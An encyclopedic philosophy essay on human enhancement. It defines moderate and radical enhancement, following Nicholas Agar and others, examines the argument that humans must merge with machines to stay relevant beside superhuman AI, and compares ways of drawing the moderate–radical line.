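# Moderate versus radical human enhancement as a response to superhuman AI

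## What counts as enhancement, and who disagrees about it

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a human capacity, such as memory, strength or length of life, above its normal level. Philosophers usually contrast it with therapy, which restores a capacity that illness or injury has reduced. Small examples are already common. In *Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu mention students and academics who take drugs to think better, athletes who use legal and illegal substances, and office workers who begin the day with caffeine. Some advocates hope that people will live for several centuries, think much faster than any human has, and join themselves to computers or live inside them.

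People hoped to enhance humans long before they had the technology. In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Russell Blackford finds this hope in European writers of the 1790s such as William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected science and social progress to advance together. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that people would extend their tools into living matter, and that humanity might split into two, with one part "groping unsteadily beyond" the human. In the twentieth century the eugenics movement tried to breed better people through socially biased controls on who could have children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025), that history tends to put the burden of proof on anyone who favours enhancement today.

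### Why the definition is in dispute

Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher central to the debate, distinguishes two concepts of enhancement in his commentary *A question about defining moral bioenhancement* (2013). The first is enhancement as improvement, which covers any intervention that makes a capacity better. The second is enhancement beyond human norms, which covers only improvements past the level that is normal for human beings. His example is EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. Injecting it is therapy for someone with anaemia and enhancement for a healthy rider in the Tour de France. Agar thinks the debate needs both concepts.

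The best-known definition of enhancement as improvement is the welfarist one, which Savulescu developed with Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane. Under it, a change in someone's biology or psychology is an enhancement if it raises that person's chances of a good life in the circumstances. Four cases, some more ordinary than others, show how much the welfarist and beyond-norms definitions differ and where each has problems.

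Glasses let a short-sighted person see about as well as other people do, so they are therapy on the beyond-norms definition and an enhancement on a broad one. Laser surgery that gave the same person sharper sight than almost anyone else would be an enhancement on both, provided the sharper sight did the person some good. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2008) raise a further difficulty with a list that runs from laser eye surgery to contact lenses, glasses, software that enlarges text, and finally a personal assistant who does all the paperwork. Each step moves the help further from the body. If everything on the list is an enhancement, then so is every tool, and the word means no more than "technology". If only internal changes qualify, somebody has to explain where the inside begins and why that boundary should matter morally. The legal scholar John Danaher,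 in his essay *Enhancement*, accepts both kinds, counting a mood-altering drug as an internal enhancement and a car or a book as an external one.

Caffeine is harder to classify. Bostrom and Roache treat the office worker's coffee as a clear case of enhancement, and the German bioethics centre DRZE notes that coffee, tea and even alcohol qualify on a broad understanding. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats caffeine as a borderline case, since it is a drug that heightens alertness but drinking coffee is a social practice outside medicine. On the beyond-norms definition, the answer depends on the drinker's state. A cup of coffee restores a driver's usual alertness after a bad night, but may raise it above that level after eight hours' sleep. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point about surgery. An operation that strengthens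 the ankle treats an injured cyclist but enhances a healthy one, so the entry concludes that only uses of a technology, not technologies themselves, can be enhancing.

Schooling probably does more for most people's reasoning than any pill on sale, and on the welfarist definition it is an enhancement. In a 2012 piece for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, Blackford objected that a definition that also covers nutrition, sports training and moral teaching does not explain why enhancement is controversial. Most writers exclude schooling by limiting the term to biomedical or technological means. This is a convention based on how a capacity is improved, since the size of the gain does not distinguish schooling from a drug. Schooling also exposes a weakness in the idea of a norm. Where every child goes to school, the normal level of arithmetic already includes the gains from schooling, and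 any improvement that reaches everybody becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next one.

In *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher imagines a drug that lets people put on far more weight than human beings normally can. The drug would push a capacity beyond the normal range, so it would be an enhancement under a definition that mentions only norms, which seems absurd. Danaher reads Agar as avoiding this problem the way Bostrom does, by allowing only certain capacities, such as intelligence, height and stamina, to be candidates for enhancement. But choosing those capacities requires judging which ones are worth having, and Agar wanted a definition free of such judgements. He had good reason to, since opponents of enhancement would automatically lose the argument if the word simply meant improvement.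 The welfarist definition handles the drug easily, because massive weight gain would make most lives worse, but it makes enhancement good by definition.

### The line between therapy and enhancement

Doctors, insurers and governments need a workable line between treatment and enhancement to decide what medicine owes patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to draw it. The first defines treatment as whatever the medical profession's standards of care endorse, but the profession has long taken on new kinds of problems, and this definition gives no principled reason to exclude any. The second defines treatment as restoring the functioning that is normal for a person's age and sex. Vaccination then looks like enhancement, since it can raise resistance to disease above the normal level, and a champion whose injury leaves her merely average has no claim to care. The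 third ties treatment to a diagnosable disease, so growth hormone is treatment for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a child with normal levels. The problem with this definition is that it isn't hard to coin a new disease when somebody wants to sell a remedy.

Bostrom and Roache illustrate the point with a numerical example. A woman's cognitive capacity is two standard deviations above average, a level that roughly one person in forty exceeds, until a neurological disease lowers it by one. Curing her is therapy, even though she is still well above average and the cure raises her further. A man who starts two standard deviations below average and gains one has been enhanced, yet he remains below most people. Bostrom and Roache also think that restoring an 80-year-old's stamina, sight and reaction time to what they were in his twenties could be called therapy as naturally as enhancement.

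These puzzles are a problem only for people who attach moral weight to the boundary, for instance by holding that therapy deserves public support and enhancement does not. The word is still useful despite disputes about cases like coffee. Danaher admits that the beyond-norms definition has flaws but still prefers it, because some changes lie so far outside the normal range that no other name fits. Examples are working at a high mental level for days without sleep, having the strength of ten people, and living past 120 in good health.

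### The main kinds of technology

Stimulant drugs are the most familiar kind of enhancement, as when a healthy student takes a medicine for attention disorders to study longer. Danaher warns that most trials of existing enhancement technologies have found modest and often ambiguous effects, and he considers this gap between talk and results the most persuasive objection to the whole debate.

Embryo selection and gene editing both act before birth. In embryo selection, a fertility clinic tests the DNA of several embryos without changing it, and the parents choose which one to implant. Parents who want a tall child could pick the embryo with the greatest predicted height. Gene editing changes the embryo's DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (Agar, 2024)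 begins with this case and the question of what to say about twins who may have been enhanced.

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Paralysed people have used implanted interfaces to move a cursor by trying to move a hand, which is therapy. An implant that gave a healthy person the abilities of a chess computer would be enhancement. Uploading would go further by copying a mind into a computer, where it would run without a body. Nobody knows how to do this, or whether the copy would be the same person.

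### Bioconservatives and transhumanists

*The Ethics of Human Enhancement* (Giubilini and Sanyal, 2015) divides the field into permissive, restrictive and conservative camps. For debates about radical change to human beings, a more useful division is between bioconservatives, who oppose enhancement as such; transhumanists, who welcome it; and moderates, who accept some of it.

Bioconservatives accept healing but object to enhancement. The physician and ethicist Leon Kass argues that people learn from teaching and practice by understanding them, whereas a drug works on someone who "plays no role at all". He also thinks that very long lives would lose their meaning. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, fears that enhancement replaces real achievement with hollow victories and so diminishes character. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries mainly about parents designing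 their children, since a child whose genes carry someone else's plan may struggle to see her life as her own. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries about equality because he believes that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could alter. These objections differ enough that answering one may not answer the others.

Transhumanists deny that the boundary between therapy and enhancement matters morally. Bostrom and Roache say that people should develop enhancements and make them available for the same reasons that they develop medicines. They disagree with Kass about long life. They estimate that life expectancy would be around 1,000 years if ageing stopped and everyone kept the yearly risk of death of a person in their late teens or early twenties. They expect that people who knew from youth that they might live so long would take up projects lasting centuries.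 Other prominent transhumanists are the philosopher Max More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human beings to merge with their machines.

### Agar and the moderate position

Agar, now professor of ethics at the University of Waikato, entered the debate defending enhancement. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) he argued that parents should be free to choose genetic improvements for their children, with the state intervening only to prevent harmful choices and changes that would narrow a child's own future. He used the word "eugenics" deliberately, and thought the liberal kind was defensible because parents, not governments, would choose. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he turned against the transhumanists without joining the bioconservatives. He still holds that enhancement is generally good, but that people can have too much of it.

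The later debate relies on the definitions in Agar's 2014 book, and Blackford quotes them in full. Moderate enhancement improves a person's important traits and powers "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement improves them "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Genetic modification that gave an ordinary person the speed of today's elite athletes would be moderate. Leonard Fleck, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists some of Agar's radical cases: running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years, and having an intellect a thousand times faster and more creative than any at present. Agar grants that the border between the two is vague and focuses his argument on the clear cases.

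He therefore draws the line in a different place from bioconservatives. His line separates small enhancements from enormous ones, however people achieve them, and most of the puzzles about vaccination and growth hormone do not affect it. He still needs an account of what is possible for human beings.

Most of Agar's argument concerns prudential value, meaning what is good for the person whose life it is. Whether an enhancement is morally permissible is a separate question. EPO might be good for a cyclist's career, wealth and happiness but unfair to the other riders. Conversely, Bostrom and Roache point out that a liberal society lets people spend their lives on computer games and daytime television even if others think such lives not worthwhile, so a proof that a thousand-year life would be bad for the person living it would not by itself justify a ban. If Agar concludes that radical enhancement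 would be bad for him, he has a reason to refuse it but not yet a reason to stop anyone else.

Prudential value can be instrumental, when something brings about other good things for a person, or intrinsic, when it is good for the person in itself. Agar accepts that vastly greater intelligence would have instrumental value, since it could speed up science and produce cures, but claims that people would lose things of intrinsic value along the way. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher explains the disagreement as one between two ideals. On the objective ideal, which Agar attributes to Kurzweil and More, additional capacity may bring diminishing benefits but never leaves its owner worse off. On the anthropocentric ideal, value to a human being can fall once a capacity goes too far, so an extra 100 IQ points might be good for someone and an extra 500 bad. Fleck was unpersuaded either way.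 He thought radical enhancement "much too vague and speculative" for firm moral judgements, and suggested that philosophers might leave it to science fiction writers.

Fast progress in AI during 2025 and 2026 made Agar's advice to stay near the human range harder to follow. As AI systems overtook skilled people in parts of mathematics and programming, the top of that range was no longer the highest level of ability available in those fields. Someone who agrees with Agar now has to consider what people near the human range could still contribute, and whether staying there would remain a real choice if others went beyond it.

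## The argument that humans must merge with machines to stay relevant

Many transhumanists doubt that people could go on living near the human range as Agar advises, because they expect machines to outthink everyone who stays there. Their remedy is to merge with the machines. Merging, in this debate, means joining a person's brain to computing machinery, or replacing parts of the brain with it, so that the machine does part of the person's thinking. The keep-pace argument is the argument that only merging, or some other radical enhancement, can keep human beings relevant beside superhuman AI. Its defenders mostly make it in blog posts and interviews, and they tend to leave some of the steps unstated. Written out in full, it has five premises:

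1. AI will exceed unenhanced human beings in nearly all cognitive work.
2. People whom machines exceed in this way lose their relevance.
3. No enhancement within the human range closes the gap.
4. Merging with machines closes it.
5. Losing relevance is worse than anything that radical enhancement costs.

The conclusion is that humans should merge with machines. Premises 1 to 3 do not establish this on their own, because someone could accept all of them and decide that people must learn to live well without keeping up. The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody will stop the development of superhuman AI.

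### Chalmers's four options

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses the term AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He sees four possible places for humanity in a world with such systems.

The first possible outcome is extinction. The second is isolation, in which people survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side or the other lives in a virtual world. The third is inferiority, in which humans and machines share a world and interact, but humans are the lesser party. The fourth is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves.

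Chalmers arrives at integration by ruling out extinction, isolation and inferiority from "a self-interested standpoint", which is also the standpoint of Agar's argument about prudential value. He takes extinction to be obviously undesirable. He thinks isolation will put many people off because it resembles a country that closes itself to progress elsewhere. Inferiority may not work at all, he argues, since artificial systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it "threatens to greatly diminish the significance of our lives". Even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, he thinks it would be much better for humans to be their peers.

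The argument depends heavily on rejecting inferiority. Chalmers hedges this step ("may be unworkable", "threatens") and covers it in a few lines. He does not explain why a life loses significance when someone else is far more capable. The four options also describe humanity as a whole, but some people might integrate while others refused, and those who refused would be inferior to the enhanced people as well as to the machines.

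Chalmers writes that people will probably have to give up their biological core altogether to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run. The integration he has in mind therefore goes well beyond an implant in an otherwise ordinary brain. It could happen gradually, with tiny devices that each learn to do the work of a single neuron and then replace it, until no original neurons were left. Another route would be to upload the whole brain and enhance the copy. Chalmers accepts that either route raises the questions of whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

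### The case that Kurzweil, Musk and Altman make

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his long-standing forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He expects that during the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this merger will have multiplied human intelligence about a millionfold. The cloud would work as extra layers of a person's own cortex, so the person would have no machine rival to keep up with. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), a critical article by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

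Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. The following year he told a summit in Dubai that people must learn to communicate directly with machines or risk irrelevance, as The Verge Today reported. He thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people can get their thoughts out. According to Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies, he compared a person's typing speed of 10 bits per second with a computer's trillion. He has argued that with a fast enough connection, the AI "would be you" and would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system, the older part of the brain associated with emotion. People don't feel that their cortex has overtaken them, and Musk hopes they will come to see the AI in the same way.

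Musk's reasons for merging with machines include safety and the distribution of power as well as usefulness. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that once *Homo sapiens* became much cleverer than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and that the same could happen to humans. He also wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that no single party could monopolise it. In 2024 he still described closer symbiosis with AI, through faster communication, as Neuralink's long-term goal (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a*).

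Musk's forecasts for AI leave little time to reach that goal. In The Economist's July interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to lose control in about ten. Neuralink has so far implanted its device in people with paralysis and similar conditions. Its president, DJ Seo, expected the first otherwise healthy person to receive one in "about three to four years", according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. If both men are right, AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence within a few years of the first implant in a healthy person.

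In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped", an assumption that the five premises leave out. He expected two species to fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humans might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do. Altman used the word "merge" loosely, to cover electrodes in the brain but also everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought that phones and social media had already begun the process.

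In January 2026 Altman's new company, Merge Labs, announced that it had raised $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI, one of the investors, expects brain-computer interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. The announcement does not mention rival species or humans fading away. Interacting with AI more naturally is a much more modest aim than merging with it, since the AI could stay separate from its user. Merge Labs hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue by using molecules and ultrasound, and it thinks of the work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). That schedule might suit Kurzweil's date of 2045, but it would be far too slow for Musk's.

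### Other versions of the case

Elise Bohan, an Australian scholar of transhumanism, makes a case for enhancement that relies less on rivalry with AI. In *Future Superhuman* (2022), she argues that "ape-brained meat sacks" need technological upgrades to meet this century's challenges. The phrase is quoted from *Are you just an 'ape-brained meatsack'*, an account of the book on the critical website MercatorNet. The claim that people must upgrade "to stay competitive" with AI is the website's interpretation. On this account, Bohan's reason is that human brains are poorly suited to the problems they face. If AI systems could solve those problems themselves, that reason would become weaker, while the fear of falling behind the systems would grow.

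The policy writer Dean Ball worries that people will be unable to follow what is happening. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with the information, invention and complexity that AI will release. He expected most of this augmentation to come from wearable devices, without surgery. He was more candid than most defenders about premise 4, admitting that nobody knows whether such technology would let humans keep pace. He argued for trying anyway because humans may well lose their primacy otherwise.

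Bashkansky (2026), a researcher who left OpenAI in July for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text, gives one of the year's fullest restatements of the argument in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Bashkansky imagines wearing a headband at work in 2027 while software turns vague thoughts about a graph into instructions for an AI agent. By 2035, devices would also write to the brain, and the AI would feel like another limb. Bashkansky likes the plan because AI "directly empowers humans rather than replacing us", but says the outcome depends on how superhuman society decides to make its AI systems, and that people might choose to slow down. The argument is easier to defend if they do, because people would then only have to keep up with AI whose progress was being limited.

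Investors have picked up the idea too. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that many in Silicon Valley expect humans to be "willing — and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains to take advantage of AI. If employers or rivals forced people to merge, comparing the benefits and drawbacks for each person would no longer settle the argument.

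### What relevance means

Premise 2 conflates at least five things a person could lose. The first is the ability to earn a living, which Musk had partly in mind when he said that a fast link to the brain might solve "the usefulness problem". The second is power, meaning a say in what happens, which underlies Musk's talk of control and monopoly and Kurzweil's remark about influencing the debate. The third is an understanding of the world, which is Ball's worry. The fourth is safety, the subject of Altman's story of two species and Musk's story of the zoo. Project Syndicate's *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?* even summarises Musk's view as a choice between enhancement and elimination. The fifth is standing, meaning whether others regard a person as someone who counts, which is the main concern in Chalmers's wish for humans to be peers of the machines.

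A person can lose one of these kinds of relevance and keep the other four. Suppose a woman has translated contracts from Portuguese for thirty years, and an AI system now does the work better for almost nothing. She loses her income as a translator, but she still understands contracts as well as she ever did and notices when her own bank sends her a bad one. She still sits on the town council and votes on its budget. Her neighbours think no less of her, and nobody is threatening her life.

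Ball, by contrast, expects everyone to command the equivalent of a company of a thousand AI workers, whose dealings with one another humans may not understand in detail. The person at the top would have income and formal power but would no longer know why the company did much of what it did. That power might not last, because someone who cannot follow a decision cannot easily object to it. So the kinds of relevance are distinct but connected, and a defender of premise 2 could argue that losing one tends to lead to losing the rest.

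That argument would need evidence for each link, because without it the word changes meaning between premises. Premise 2 is strongest when the loss is paid work, which most people would find the easiest loss to believe in. Premise 5 is most convincing when the loss is death or subjugation, since people would give up a great deal to avoid those. But few people would replace their brain neuron by neuron to keep a job. The keep-pace argument works only if the same loss is both likely without merging and bad enough to justify merging.

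### Which premises moderates accept

Moderates usually grant premise 1, at least for the sake of argument, but they need not accept any particular date. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. If AI never surpassed people in more than a few fields, the pressure to merge would be weaker and moderates would have an easier case.

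They usually grant premise 3 as well, and it nearly follows from premise 1. If AI systems exceed even the best humans, then raising everyone to the level of the best humans still leaves them behind. A simple model by Kenta Kitamura shows how little time such gains might buy. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, treats the ability of the natural brain as a constant, Φ_H, and lets the ability of AI grow exponentially:

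Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0)e^(kt)

Here t is time and k is the rate of growth. AI matches humans when Φ_AI(t) equals Φ_H. An enhancement that multiplies human ability by a factor M delays that moment by ln(M)/k. If AI's ability doubles every year, making everyone 50% more able would delay it by about seven months. The exact delay means little, because the model rests on assumptions rather than data and a single number is a crude measure of ability. Still, a fixed improvement cannot keep up with exponential growth for long.

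The same arithmetic is also a problem for premise 4, which moderates attack. An implant that made people eight times as able would delay their falling behind by three years. Defenders can reply that the gain from merging would keep growing, because the machine half of the person would improve along with other machines. Kitamura accepts that the combined capacity of brain and machine has no upper limit, but argues that a decision counts as a person's own only if the brain does the processing that settles it, and the brain can take in only so much of what the machine sends. Past that point, the pair may still compete with AI, but the machine is making the decisions.

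Someone who agrees with Musk that the machine would be part of the person will reject Kitamura's assumption that only processing in the brain counts. Someone who accepts that assumption has to enlarge the biological brain or replace it. Kitamura suggests adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and assumes that the threat to a person's identity rises with the amount of tissue added. Chalmers expects people to replace the biological brain entirely. In both cases, the changes that do most to close the gap with AI also pose the greatest threat to identity, so strengthening premise 4 in this way makes premise 5 harder to accept.

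Torres raises a different problem for premise 4, arguing that uploaded people would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species. If so, merging would replace humans rather than keep them relevant. Altman leaves room for this reading when he writes of humanity designing its "own descendants". Torres also doubts that the rich would let everyone else join them. Mary Harrington, a British columnist who debated Bohan, similarly thinks that technologies for altering the body have so far mostly benefited people who already have power. If only a minority could merge, premise 4 would be true only of that minority.

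Premise 2 can be disputed. A person's relevance may not depend on how they rank against machines, and law or public policy might protect people's income and power without any change to their brains. Moderates dispute premise 5 using Agar's anthropocentric ideal, on which what people lose by merging could outweigh what they keep.

That objection applies only to radical forms of merging, and it isn't clear that all forms are radical. Ball expects people to wear their devices, and Bashkansky expects most people to be content with a headband. Anyone can take off a headband, and it leaves the brain as it was. But a person wearing one might direct AI systems so well that their combined powers reached the level Agar calls radical. Whether the headband is radical then depends on whether the definition counts only what the person can do or also what the machine does for them.

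## Where moderate enhancement ends and radical enhancement begins

There are at least five ways to draw the line between moderate and radical enhancement, and whether a headband or an implant counts as radical depends on which one is used. Four imaginary cases make them easier to compare. A drug gives a person of average memory the best memory on record. Parents pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence, and their daughter grows up to be extremely clever. A runner finishes a marathon in fifteen minutes. A surgeon implants a chess computer in a healthy person's brain, and the person then plays as well as the computer.

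### Distance from the best that humans can do

Agar measures from the top of the human range. As Blackford recounts, in *Humanity's End* he had in mind capacities that "dramatically exceed" the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt, or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. By this measure the memory drug is moderate, because somebody has already had a memory that good. The selected child is moderate too, unless her intellect far exceeds Einstein's. The fifteen-minute marathon is radical, because the best runners take about two hours. It would require an average speed of 169 kilometres an hour, well above a cheetah's top speed. The chess implant is also radical. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second.

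Agar judges an enhancement only by how far it goes, whatever the method. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, found the defence of moderate enhancement unsatisfying, partly because it left him wondering where the limits lie. Agar's wording explains some of the uncertainty, because an improvement could go beyond "close to" what is now possible but not "greatly exceed" it. Blackford gives the example of a drug that lets someone sprint 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, about 4% less than Bolt's record of 9.58. He thinks people could argue about whether that is moderate or radical, but not about a runner as fast as a cheetah.

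Measurement is a larger problem. Seconds and years can measure a marathon time or a lifespan beyond the human record, but an IQ score only shows how a person ranks among other people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 260 scores 140 or more. About one in 76 billion would score 200 or more, and there are only about eight billion people to rank. An extra 500 IQ points, as in Danaher's account of Agar, therefore has no exact meaning. Agar's line is easy to apply to running, lifespan and chess, but hard to apply to general intelligence, the capacity that matters most in a comparison with superhuman AI.

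### Distance from the person's own starting point

The welfarist definition compares people with their own previous state, and the size of the change from that state could also separate moderate enhancement from radical. The memory drug would then be radical, because it greatly improves an average person's memory, even though it keeps them within the human range. A drug that made the record-holder 1% better would be moderate, even though it would take her beyond that range.

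Comparing enhanced people with their own starting points has some merit, because a person who wakes up with a record memory faces a bigger upheaval than a champion who improves slightly. But two people with equally good memories could then fall on different sides of the line only because one of them started lower. Schooling is a worse problem, because it takes a five-year-old from being unable to read to writing essays and doing algebra, and nobody calls that radical. A child born through embryo selection has no starting point. She was never less clever than she is, and if her parents had picked another embryo, they would have had a different child.

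### What training could have achieved

*May the blessed man win*, a paper on the ethics of doping in sport, distinguishes three degrees of doping. Bypassing doping takes athletes to a level they could have reached through better training, food and coaching. Individual-surpassing doping takes them past anything they could have reached that way but keeps them within the limits of the species. Species-surpassing doping takes them to a "superhuman" level. Agar's radical enhancement closely matches species-surpassing doping, while his moderate enhancement covers the other two.

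The paper compares people to plants to explain why someone might object to individual-surpassing doping in particular. A gardener who gives a seed good soil and light finds out what the seed can do, but one who alters the seed makes something new. Someone who thinks this difference matters could draw the line between moderate and radical enhancement at each person's own potential. The paper criticises this reverence for natural talent because it protects the advantage of people who happened to inherit good bodies.

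A line at each person's potential is also hard to apply, since nobody knows what an average person could achieve with perfect training. If the record-holder for memory relied on techniques anyone can learn, the drug only saves years of practice, but if she was born with an unusual brain, it takes people past their own potential. The selected child's intelligence is her natural potential, so she doesn't fit any of the three degrees, which is an odd result for anyone who worries about parents designing their children.

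### A difference of kind

An enhancement might also count as radical if it gave people a kind of ability that humans lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists new sensory and motor abilities among the possible future results of genetic and neurological manipulation. Suppose an implant gave someone a faint sense of magnetic north, like the one some birds have. Agar's definitions compare levels of a capacity, but humans have no existing level of this one to compare.

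If an enhancement is radical when it adds a new kind of ability, a faint magnetic sense would be radical even if it were less useful than a pocket compass. A fifteen-minute marathon would not be, because humans can already run. A chess implant could be classified either way, since its owner plays an ordinary human game using a search that no human brain performs. An enhancement could instead count as radical if it were either large enough or new in kind, but that would put the faint magnetic sense in the same category as a thousand-year life.

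### Treatment and everything beyond it

Bioconservatives draw their line earlier, between restoring health and improving on it. All four cases go beyond restoring health, so this line cannot separate the memory drug from the fifteen-minute marathon, as a moderate needs to do. It can also conflict with Agar's line. Blackford notes that a growing number of biomedical researchers see ageing as a disease, and on that view a drug that halted ageing would be therapy. If people taking it lived far longer than Calment, it would also be a radical enhancement by Agar's line.

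*The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality* considers what might follow if being biologically normal had no moral weight. There would seem to be as much reason to raise someone's IQ from 100 to 130 as from 70 to 100, if the two gains improved people's lives equally. Many people would still want to help the person at 70 first. That intuition may justify giving treatment priority in a health budget, but it gives no reason to forbid raising an IQ from 100 to 130.

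*Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organisation that promotes conversation between Christianity and science, treats restorative and enhancement technologies separately. Its contributors did not reach a consensus, but its introduction accepts that enhancement is not necessarily opposed to a Christian worldview.

In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication, the Vatican's International Theological Commission defines enhancement as improving human abilities beyond what is "normal or average". It asks up to what point such improvement is permissible. This is a question of degree, like Agar's. The Commission welcomes medical gains and accepts that the wish to surpass oneself belongs to human nature, but it objects when surpassing means replacing or suppressing the human. It asks whether transhumanism would produce "an exceptional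 human being" or "forms of exception to the authentic human being". Its test is a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible", which would not settle an argument about the memory drug. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls for accepting human limitations as "a natural and positive reality". This principle needs a further test to separate moderate from radical enhancement, because an average memory and the inability to run at 169 kilometres an hour are both human limitations.

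The table shows how the five lines sort the four cases.

| Case | Distance from the human maximum | Distance from own starting point | Sports-ethics division | Difference of kind | Therapy or enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that gives an average person the best memory on record | Moderate | Radical | Bypassing or individual-surpassing | Same kind | Enhancement |
| Child selected for very high intelligence | Moderate | No starting point | None of the three degrees | Same kind | Enhancement |
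| Fifteen-minute marathon | Radical | Radical | Species-surpassing | Same kind | Enhancement |
| Chess computer in the brain | Radical | Radical | Species-surpassing | Disputable | Enhancement |

Agar's line works best for these cases because it classifies every one and puts the memory drug and the marathon in different categories. But it is based on how high a person's capacity ends up, which is a poor guide to how much an enhancement would change the world.

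### Large changes within the human range

Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, distinguish enhancement within the normal human range from "supranormal" enhancement, which goes beyond what any human can now do. They criticize philosophers for concentrating on the supranormal kind, which may never be feasible, and neglecting gains within the normal range, some of which are already available. They write that it would be dramatic if most people had an IQ of 140 or lived to 110, though both figures lie well within that range. A society in which most people could reason as well as the top one in 260 do now would differ from ours far more than a society in which one person could run a marathon in fifteen minutes. On Agar's definition, the people in the first society would still be only moderately enhanced.

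Kahane and Savulescu also argue for changing human traits. Their example is serotonin, a brain chemical that affects mood and people's aversion to harming others. The present level of a trait is either the best one, too low or too high. Evolution favoured whatever helped distant ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were the best. Levels also differ between people, so even if one level were best, most people would not have it. Anyone who opposes both raising and lowering a trait therefore has to explain why its present level is right.

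Moderates can agree with all of this, but the argument may also support radical enhancement. If evolution did not aim at the best level, that level may lie outside the human range. Kahane and Savulescu don't need to settle this, since they claim only that there is plenty of room for improvement within the range. Agar needs a separate reason for stopping near the top, and he bases it on what people value in their activities.

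### The vagueness objection

Agar's line between moderate and radical enhancement is vague, and a critic can use that against it. Suppose a drug raises intelligence by one point on some suitable scale. One point seems too small to turn a moderate enhancement into a radical one or to harm anyone. If that is true at every level, a person could take the drug a thousand times without ever becoming radically enhanced or being harmed. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to prove that a heap remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

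The reasoning also works in the opposite direction. A fifteen-minute marathon is radical, and a marathon that takes one second longer is surely radical too. After 6,300 such steps, a two-hour marathon also counts as radical, though the best runners already run about that fast. An argument that makes every enhancement both moderate and radical must contain a mistake, even if philosophers disagree about where it is.

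Part of the mistake is calling each step "harmless", since a step may do harm too small for anyone to notice. If, to use an invented figure, each extra point past a certain level removed 0.2% of the remaining value in a person's life, nobody would notice the loss from one point, but only about 37% would remain after 500. According to McBain, Agar holds that the goods people find within their activities increase with enhancement up to a point and then decline. Such a decline could be serious even if it had no sharp starting point.

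Agar and Blackford both set the grey area aside and argue about clear cases, which people can tell apart without an exact border. This is usually enough for a personal choice, because a person who thinks radical enhancement would be bad for her can stay well short of the border without knowing exactly where it is. If she enhances herself a little at a time, though, she may need a rule of her own, because each next step will look harmless. *Weak transhumanism* presents moderate enhancement as a path to the radical kind.

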